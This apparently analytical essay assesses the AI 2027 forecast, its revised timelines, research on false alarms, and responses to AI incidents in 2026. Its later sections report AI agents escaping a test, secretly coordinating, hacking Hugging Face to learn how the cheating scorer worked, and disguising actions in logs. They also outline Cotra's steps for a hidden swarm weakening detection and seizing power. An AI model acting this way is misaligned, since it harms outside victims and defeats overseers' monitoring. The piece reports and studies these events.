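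The largest change came on 10 November. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, a level the scenario does not reach until five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

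All the forecasters on the team now expected AI to surpass the best human researchers at AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed it down. They gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The top of that range is higher than the chance Kokotajlo gave when he published the scenario.

Other informed people think this goes too far. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, but "not so far under". Tadepalli (2026) had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier post, but argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that they concern only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect AGI to take much longer think the delay will come after AI research is automated, when AI has to learn work for which data is slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about that.

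### What was wrong with the model

*AI 2027* came with a mathematical model as well as a story. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the model, which predicted when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task its best engineer could do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extrapolated from METR's measurements of the programming tasks AI could complete, ranked by how long each would take a person. In early 2025 the best models completed 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and the forecasters assumed that the first doubling of this length would take 4.5 months.

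They gave a weight of about 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, the time needed for an unlimited number of doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

AI can therefore complete tasks of any length in less than four years. As titotal pointed out, this date doesn't depend on how good AI is at the start. An AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would reach that point in the same month.

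The model also gave implausible results when titotal ran it backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by only 3–30%. Finally, titotal drew six defensible extensions of METR's 11 data points, which ranged from a superhuman coder arriving within a year to one never arriving. In titotal's view, rough models and speculative stories were acceptable on their own, but combining them had led people to make serious life decisions on poor evidence.

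The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied in full in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. Most of the trouble with running the model backwards came from a bug in the code. Fixing the errors titotal had identified delayed the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months. After the team also addressed another critic's points and made a few other improvements, the median forecast in this version of the model, using Lifland's assumptions, moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

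The team kept the accelerating curve and said it should have had more weight. An AI that is better than people at everything can do a task of any length that people can, so the curve has to become very steep at some point. The team also defended using a model despite its flaws. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AGI will arrive, even if only that it won't come soon enough to matter.

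A 30% chance of superhuman coders within three years would justify most of the preparation that a 55% chance would, which is a good answer to the complaint that nobody should act on such a model. But it doesn't repair the damage to trust. Many readers took the scenario seriously because research appeared to support it, and few could have checked the code. Anyone who learned that corrections had almost halved one of the main probabilities had a reason to be more cautious about the others.

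### "Officially postponed"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that he now told people "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. Krishnan, the White House adviser, complained that the writers should stop calling the project *AI 2027* if they now expected 2030. Marcus, who had already dismissed the scenario as marketing for AI companies, announced that it had "officially been postponed". He added that AGI was never going to arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

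Marcus also said that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. This overstated their agreement, because a median of around 2030 gives AGI about an even chance of arriving by then, which is still cause for concern. On 22 November, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's website to clear up the confusion between their most likely year and their medians.

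The confusion got worse after the team released a new model at the end of December. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then. In January the *Guardian* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and the *Irish Examiner* ran the same article as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. TechCentral.ie reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and expected superintelligence in 2034.

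According to the AI Futures Project, these reports and several others contained two errors. They compared the old most likely year with a new median, which makes any delay look longer. They also attributed to Kokotajlo the default dates on the new model's website, which were based on Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of less than three years, while the headlines implied seven.

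In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still repeated the false claim that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. By then, his forecasts had been getting earlier for six months.

Journalists were partly to blame, but the team accepted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* noted that the scenario's first footnote said the medians were later than the dates in the story, but people who hear about a scenario on a podcast don't read its footnotes. The essayist whom MIRI published in 2025 had predicted this kind of backlash and wished the team had warned of it more visibly.

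### How fast reality has moved

The predicted events were not yet due in 2025, so anyone who called the forecast wrong that year was judging its authors' change of mind. A better test is to compare the scenario with what has happened so far. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. By July, with more data, the team's estimate of the pace had risen to about 75%.

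The scenario's most dangerous period, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, takes up 2027, which starts 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that period would take 21 / 0.65 = 32 months, so it would begin in December 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. At 75%, the period would begin around August 2027 and end in late 2028. These calculations assume a constant pace. Progress will be slower if companies can't keep adding computing power and staff as quickly, and faster if AI speeds up research.

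The team graded its own forecast and may have been lenient because its reputation was at stake. It did admit some clear misses. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI companies together by mid-2026, but this had not happened. Public concern about AI had also barely changed in a survey the team used to measure it, though the team had expected more concern by then. This second miss is awkward for anyone who thinks the scenario worked as a warning.

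Calling the scenario postponed was premature, and the events of 2026 have made it look more so, but they have not shown that the scenario was right. The year it describes does not begin until January 2027, and AI systems that write nearly all of a company's code are still several steps short of the story's Agent-4.

### How much a missed date should matter

Suppose 2027 ends without AGI. How much less should people trust Kokotajlo? It depends on how confident they think he was. Imagine a reader who is undecided between his view, which gave AGI a 40% chance by the end of that year, and a sceptic's view, which gave it 2%. The reader starts out thinking each view equally likely to be the better guide. If AGI does not arrive, Kokotajlo gave that outcome a 60% chance and the sceptic gave it 98%. The reader's confidence in Kokotajlo should then fall from 50% to

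0.60 / (0.60 + 0.98) = 38%

That is a modest fall. If AGI did arrive in time, the same reader's confidence in him should rise to about 95%, because the sceptic had thought that almost impossible.

A reader who knows only the title and thinks Kokotajlo was 95% sure of 2027 should lower their confidence in him from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.98), or about 5%. The forecast and the outcome are the same in both cases, so almost all of the extra damage comes from the mistaken belief that he was sure. It therefore matters a lot that the scenario put the year in its title and the doubts in a footnote.

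People don't update their beliefs so neatly, however. Most research on how people respond to false alarms is about weather warnings.

### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, with no tornado in the area covered. Some places have many more false alarms than others. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) used this variation to look for a false-alarm effect, in which people become less willing to heed warnings after earlier false alarms. They compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for tornado strength and other differences.

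Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. When that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths rose by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%, depending on how Simmons and Sutter defined the area and the period. The amount of advance notice people got had an effect of about the same size. If forecasters warned of more tornadoes by issuing more false alarms, they would save few additional lives.

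Surveys give mixed results. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States about tornado warnings. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to take protective action. Respondents had little idea how common false alarms were, and generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who believed false alarms were frequent were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

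In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. But people's beliefs about the false-alarm rate did not predict what they did. In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a warning.

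These studies differ partly because they measure different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, which don't show why people were hurt or killed. A place with many false alarms might also have more mobile homes or more tornadoes at night, and no statistical model can account for every such difference. Surveys record what people say they would do, but many who say they would take shelter don't. Residents and forecasters may also define a false alarm differently. If a tornado touches down ten miles away, a resident may think the warning was justified, while the official records for that resident's area count it as false.

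The casualty figures are better evidence about behaviour than the surveys, which tell us more about what people think. Together, they suggest that false alarms can make people slower to act even if they don't consciously decide to stop trusting the forecaster. The effect does not appear everywhere, and its size is uncertain.

All of these people had lived through many warnings, whereas a study of hurricanes is closer to the case of a single false alarm. In the summer of 1996, South Carolina authorities told coastal residents to leave before Hurricane Bertha, which came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two months later they did the same for Hurricane Fran, which also missed. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter reported that the first false alarm had little influence on what people decided the second time. Many residents made their own decisions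 based on the storm's strength and likely path, not the official order alone.

### When nothing happens

A false alarm can also make the danger itself seem smaller, even to people who still trust the person who warned them. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) and later work. In one experiment, people operated an imaginary Mars rover and learned that a sandstorm was very likely and would have a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half also learned that the rover had already driven through storms without damage. About three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

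The people who drove on had some reason to, since in real life a machine that has survived several storms may well be tougher than its designers thought. But the instructions gave the 40% risk as a fact, and earlier luck did not change it. Dillon and Tinsley argue that organisations such as NASA make the same mistake when they treat a flight that survived a fault as evidence that the fault is safe.

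Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) later found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that didn't happen. They become more careful when something reminds them how close the disaster came, such as a tree that fell just beside the house.

If 2027 ends without a catastrophe, most people will not have seen anything nearly go wrong, and they may feel reassured even if AI companies have come much closer to building a system they can't control. In *AI 2027*, life is improving for most people when they lose their last chance to change course. A quiet year might reassure a reader who remembered only the date, but not one who understood this part of the story.

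### Predictions that expired

Dated predictions of environmental disaster are the closest precedent for a scenario with a year in its title. In *Apocalypse Now? Communicating Extreme Forecasts* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed without the predicted event. About 43% of the 79 predictions gave a date with no mention of uncertainty about it.

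The average time until the predicted disaster also barely changed, from 22 years in predictions made before 2000 to 21 years in later ones. Some people repeated a failed prediction with a new date. Rode and Fischbeck argued that this gives the public a reason to ignore forecasts from scientists, even though the climate has warmed much as most climate models predicted.

Their argument is plausible, but they studied the predictions, not the people who heard them. Public concern about climate change rose in many countries over the same decades, as dozens of these dates passed. The failed predictions didn't stop concern from growing there, though it might have grown more without them.

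Kokotajlo's record differs from this pattern. His median for AGI was about 50 years away in 2018 and about five years away in January 2026, and it has moved both earlier and later. A forecaster who uses evidence well should be as likely to move the date earlier as later at the next update, since a forecaster who expected to move it in one direction could do so now. Someone whose date keeps moving later and never earlier is probably too pessimistic, too attached to the warning, or both.

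But the return to 2027 creates a new risk. If the year passes without AI taking over AI research, the same team will have missed the same date twice, the second time with more confidence, and critics will have a stronger case than they had in November 2025.

### How similar is a scenario to a tornado warning?

Tornado research is useful because it counts real casualties, but there are reasons not to apply its numbers to *AI 2027*. The National Weather Service issues thousands of warnings, and people learn within an hour whether each one was right. Kokotajlo's team has published only a few scenarios, and readers must wait years to find out whether one was right. One wrong date gives readers much less reason to get into the habit of ignoring warnings than repeated false alarms would, as the hurricane study also suggests.

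Trust in a scenario is also easier to lose than trust in a tornado warning. Real tornadoes keep restoring people's respect for the warnings, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, so people who warn about one can't point to earlier warnings that proved right. Sheltering from a tornado takes a family an hour, whereas slowing down AI could cost a company billions of dollars. Companies and officials who would lose from a slowdown have a motive to publicise every missed date, and no one has a comparable interest in discrediting tornado sirens.

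If the public treats everyone worried about AI as one group, a missed date from the AI Futures Project could also make people less likely to believe a later warning from METR or a government laboratory. Research on one weather agency can't show how far distrust would spread from one forecaster to others. The evidence supports a value above zero, but not a large one, for c, the earlier formula's term for lost trust, at least after one miss.

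### Reducing the damage

The best-supported remedy is to state probabilities. Someone told that an event has a 30% chance of happening hasn't been misled if it doesn't happen. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. A computer advised them, and some of its warnings of ice were false alarms. Reducing the false alarms slightly did not make people follow the advice significantly more often. Telling them the probability of freezing made them more willing to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

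*AI 2027* gave probabilities, but not where most people would see them. A subtitle such as "a 40% chance by the end of 2027" would have been less catchy, but it might have prevented much of the trouble in November. The drawback is that a reader who sees 40% may feel entitled to wait. That seems acceptable for a warning whose writers expect to be around after the date passes. The sequel's title, *AI 2040*, could cause the same confusion in reverse, because a hurried reader might miss that the date depends on an international agreement.

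Writers can also tie a warning to a milestone instead of a year. A warning such as "Once AI can do all of a company's research, superintelligence may be less than a year away" does not go out of date when 2027 ends, and officials can learn from it what to watch for. But people have to be able to tell when the milestone has been reached, and only an AI company knows whether it could do without its researchers. Such a warning therefore works best alongside rules that make companies disclose how much of their research AI is doing. Politicians are also less likely to act on it because it has no deadline.

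Publishing revisions should help too, although a revision led to the headlines of January 2026. Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn (2020) studied a similar problem in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*. Participants decided whether to close schools using snowfall forecasts, some of which changed from one day to the next. Changing a forecast reduced trust somewhat, but getting the snowfall wrong reduced it more. A forecaster who hides a change of mind to look consistent is therefore likely to lose more trust later.

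The AI Futures Project erred by publishing its revisions in a form that made it easy to compare the wrong figures. A revision should give the old and new figures for the same milestone and measure, so that journalists can quickly copy both. The team has since done this in a table and a graph, and changed its website to show Kokotajlo's forecast first.

Mowshowitz offers a useful test for people who must act on these forecasts. A plan is bad if it would take too long should the crisis come in 2027, or if it depends on the crisis coming then and has no fallback if it comes later. A government that followed this advice would lose little if the date were wrong, so it would have less reason to resent whoever supplied the date.

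### Has anyone measured the loss of trust?

Nobody appears to have measured whether *AI 2027* made people trust later warnings less. The main evidence that it did is Krishnan's complaint, Marcus's post and the headlines. Marcus had rejected the scenario from the start, so he had no trust to lose. Krishnan is a more worrying case because he was advising the White House, but nobody has shown that he ignored a later warning as a result.

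Some evidence suggests that a missed date does not always damage trust. Senators invited Kokotajlo to testify eight months after newspapers reported that he had pushed back his forecast of the end of the world, and none of the members who disagreed with him about China relied on the missed date in their arguments. But the senators had invited him to discuss AI agents that had attacked a real company, and they might have done so regardless of what happened to his forecast.

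Researchers have an unusually good chance to do better because they know in advance when the prediction will be tested. Before the end of 2027, they could ask a large group of people, including some legislative staff, how much they trust various sources on AI, then ask the same people again in early 2028. If AGI has not arrived, they could compare how trust changed between people who knew of the scenario and people who didn't, and between people who thought it presented 2027 as certain and people who knew it gave a probability. The first survey needs to come beforehand because people who already know the outcome tend to misremember what they used to believe.

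## How the response to real AI incidents in 2026 compares

In July 2026, 15 months after *AI 2027* came out, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and attacked another company. Nobody has traced a government or company decision to the scenario. The attack allows a rough comparison between how people respond to a story and to a real event, but AI was also much more powerful by then.

### The attack on Hugging Face

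OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards turned off. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that they found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face found and stopped the attack itself. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent seemed to be responsible, but it did not know whose. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the models were its own. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (OECD, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and adds that OpenAI failed to notice it for days.

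The attack on Hugging Face had an outside victim, unlike earlier cases of AI models escaping from tests. OpenAI had just reported that one of the models involved had also broken out during other tests, and Anthropic had reported that its Mythos model once got online to email a researcher.

The incident was also much bigger than it first appeared. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation on 26 August. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had found a way to exchange messages, and that roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

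Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected something much tamer. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had been wrong about. For example, she had assumed that the agents wanted the test answers, but they already had a way to get them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the automated scorer would check for cheating. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Others disguised their actions in the records, and the investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts they studied.

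OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were offline, but a mistake had left the test machines connected to the internet. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

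The earliest of these incidents happened in April but alerted no one for about three months. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute reported another case, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises. The institute had deliberately given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

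### Which responses came first

The table lists some of the main responses, with the reasons that the people behind them gave.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a coordinated way to pause AI development | AI may soon be able to build its own successors |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | The Hugging Face attack, and weak safeguards on two Anthropic models |
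| 28 July | AI company employees publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" | Companies may be close to automating AI research |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it paused training for two weeks | The attack, and signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking |
| 31 August | Anthropic describes changes to its security and alignment work | Its own models' unauthorised actions |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slowdown | Faster AI progress, and the attack |
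| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on AI agents | The attack |
| 30 November | Anthropic reveals that it has delayed training its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment |

Pressure to slow down was already building before the attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that Anthropic revealed in April that Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The Trump administration responded by becoming the gatekeeper for new models. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay urging governments to act, citing Mythos' capabilities.

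The order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models and made *Europe 2031* look prophetic also came in June. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the Commerce Department cited national security concerns without defining them.

"Pacing the Frontier" mentions no incident in its full text, which is reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It is easy to misread because it came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and a September article in Fortune (2026) stated that the wave of incidents had "prompted" it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. They warn that automated research could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the American government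 to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Anthropic endorsed the letter, citing its own research from June, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Getting rival companies to support one text within a week would have been difficult, so the work probably began before the disclosure. The attack may still have led some people to sign. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote that "recent events" had shown alignment needed more resources than they had thought.

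By the evening of 28 July, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's. If the attack had been the main motive, OpenAI's staff might have signed at a higher rate, since it happened at their company. This is only weak evidence that the attack wasn't the main motive, though, because Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a clearer link to the attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the bill names the incident as an example and would require large developers to be able to throttle their models. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, also cited inadequate safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. The other sponsor was Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked about automated AI research in 2025.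 They introduced the 15-page bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they may well have been working on it already. If so, the attack opened what Kingdon calls a window for a proposal that was nearly ready.

OpenAI's pause was a more direct response. Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also announced new security rules. OpenAI had another reason to pause. According to *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, a newsletter post from the day of the announcement, it had evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The post describes the pause as the first of its kind in the company's ten-year history.

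Anthropic paused some training too and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. They could return to their old jobs only after their teams met security targets, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

By September, some of the industry's leaders were calling for more than temporary pauses. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thought no company had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. A few days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that the attack had shown what a misaligned swarm would do. Amodei feared that within 6–12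 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### How much the response slowed AI down

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's second essay came out on 30 November. In it, he revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

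The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's 42-day delay would have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the team's model puts the median postponement of dangerous capabilities at only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, and the next model can use what they learn, so the company would recover about 39 or 40 of the 42 days.

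The same model gives better results for waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new AI model to help build the next one. Waiting periods slow the process by which AI speeds up its own development, and they apply again with each new AI model. The figures below assume that they stay in force as AI research becomes automated.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
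|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The estimates are uncertain, and they come from a team that wants a far longer slowdown than Amodei does. They also measure only time, while Amodei wanted the six weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. If Anthropic succeeds, the danger could fall by more than a delay of two or three days suggests. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, also pointed out that Anthropic was moving many researchers from making AI more capable to making it safer, which could set the company back more than the delay.

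Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", which rules out the possibility that Anthropic stopped directly because something went wrong. He may mainly have wanted to reassure readers that Anthropic was not hiding a new incident. The Hugging Face attack may still have influenced the higher standard that led to the delay, since in September he had named it as one of his two reasons for slowing down at all.

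Governments also took some steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed a new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that encouraged companies to let in outside evaluators. Both could help people learn of the next incident sooner, though neither slows development directly.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes her calling OpenAI's pause a positive sign, but cautions that nothing guarantees the companies will take enough time.

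Kokotajlo suggested a stricter test to the Senate in September. He said that if companies were really slowing down, their progress towards automating AI research would visibly slow too. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, which suggests that it was not slowing down. The attack led to decisions within weeks, but it is doubtful how much those decisions have reduced the danger.

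### Did the attack do what stories could not?

Some of these decisions only make sense as responses to a real event. Anthropic, for example, is unlikely to have checked 141,006 test runs because of a story. The months before the attack are a useful comparison because AI was already improving quickly and *AI 2027* was already famous. In those months, Anthropic called for a way to pause, but OpenAI had never paused training for this kind of reason.

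However, people disagreed about what the attack meant. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its significance. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to keep it in perspective, since OpenAI had switched off the safeguards on purpose and such disclosures "double as capability marketing". Marcus had made much the same complaint about *AI 2027*, so warnings based on real incidents can be accused of hype just as scenarios can.

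Interest surged again in late August, when METR published its 91-page report. The attack was over by then, but the report gave people a much better account of it. Amodei's September essay links to the report and describes a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. He could not have written that description from OpenAI's first account alone, so the attack became this powerful a warning only after six weeks and an independent investigation.

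In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and declared that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Fortune (2026) called this the first AI warning to have truly gone mainstream. Amodei published his essay days later, according to a *New York Times* report carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Coxon's warning was a public statement rather than a story or an incident, and its force may have come from who he was.

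### Did stories prepare people to understand it?

Many of the people who reacted most strongly had spent years thinking about AI that deceives its makers. According to Platformer, Mowshowitz remarked after METR's report came out that if somebody had posted the same events as fiction on LessWrong, readers would have dismissed them as "too on the nose". His remark suggests that those readers already knew this kind of story, since people rarely find an unfamiliar idea too obvious. It also suggests a limit to what stories can do, because in 2025 an accurate scenario about July 2026 might have seemed less believable than an inaccurate one.

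Familiarity with the idea is not evidence that *AI 2027* in particular changed anyone's reaction. Cotra's job at METR is to work out how people might lose control of AI, so she had research to draw on as well as fiction, yet she badly underestimated what the agents had done.

People's existing beliefs do seem to have affected how they interpreted the attack. The SANS article treats it as a security test that got out of hand, while Cotra treats it as a large step towards AI taking over an AI company. They also had different information, since the article calls OpenAI's findings preliminary and Cotra had helped to investigate.

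### Would it have happened anyway?

The order of events best supports the idea that AI's growing power drove much of the response. The gatekeeping, the restrictions on foreigners and Anthropic's call for a way to pause all came before July. The employees' letter is about automated research, and Amodei put faster progress first among his reasons.

Real progress can also answer objections that no story could. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander recalls critics who said dangerous AI would require somebody to "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which companies then got by ordinary means.

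There is much less evidence that fear of losing jobs drove the response. Amodei lists economic disruption among the risks of AI, but not among his two reasons for slowing down, and none of the responses in the table mentions jobs. Voters worried about jobs might still have made politicians more willing to act, but this wouldn't show up in company statements or the text of a bill.

These explanations overlap, because AI's growing power made the attack possible. The most plausible account is that rapid progress made companies and officials want a way to slow down, and the attack determined what some of them did that summer. Stories may have helped people see what was at stake, but the evidence for that is circumstantial.

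Better evidence could separate the three:

- **Drafts of the employees' letter.** A nearly finished draft from before 16 July would show that the attack did not prompt it. The times at which people signed would show whether the attack brought in more of them.
- **Repeated opinion polls.** Pollsters would need to have asked the same questions before 16 July, in early August and again in September, with separate questions about jobs and losing control of AI. A jump in August would point to the attack, and a jump only in September to METR's account of it or to Coxon's warning. A steady rise would suggest that something slower was responsible.
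- **An experiment with an invented incident.** Researchers could give *AI 2027* to a random half of a group and something unrelated to the rest. A week later, everyone would read a news report about a made-up AI incident. If stories prepare people, more of the scenario's readers should see a loss of control where others see a security lapse. The Hugging Face attack itself is too well known to use.

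### Which warning might be the last?

Other warnings have followed *AI 2027*, but it could still have been the last one that came in time, if an adequate response needed to start in 2025.

The phrase "final warning" now applies more to the Hugging Face attack than to scenario narratives. In the subtitle of a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". She says this because the agents left unusually clear evidence. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and she thinks they could easily have tried to fool human investigators instead. A later swarm might hide the evidence better, or a company might cover up the problem.

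Cotra also describes how a hidden swarm could eventually take over:

1. Agents secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company.
2. They recruit newer and more capable models, and weaken the systems that should detect them.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the swarm controls how it develops future models.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which gives the swarm a chance to seize power by force.

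She expected the most advanced agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, or by the end of February 2027. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover by then, and she later added more explanation.

One commenter doubted that "rogue agency" fit, since the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete a task. An agent that cheats on a test will not necessarily try to stay hidden for months. Cotra's argument depends on agents becoming more ambitious and deceptive as well as more capable. She notes that six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating involved a single agent tampering with its own test. She thinks another jump as large as the one since then could be enough to make agents try hard to stay hidden. That is a reason for concern, but two data points are weak evidence of a trend.

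Cotra's wording is also more cautious than the subtitle suggests. She ends by saying she is "not sure" that such a clear warning will come again before it is too late. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* quotes her as saying that this might be the "clearest" warning shot people ever get, so less clear ones could still follow. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* attributed the idea to METR, although Cotra had written that the views were her own. The commenter also dropped the "might" partway through a sentence, first writing that this "might be the last warning shot" and then calling it a total failure to do nothing about "the last warning shot". People similarly left out the probabilities in *AI 2027* when they repeated its date.

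If Cotra is right, a year without incidents could mean either that AI had become safer or that it had become better at hiding. External evaluators working inside the companies would have the best chance of telling which was true.

Her argument also applies much better to incidents than to stories, because an AI that hides its actions can keep people from learning of an incident but can't easily stop someone from writing a scenario. If an AI did this, stories and research might be the only warnings left, and people would have to act on them without the kind of proof that made OpenAI pause.
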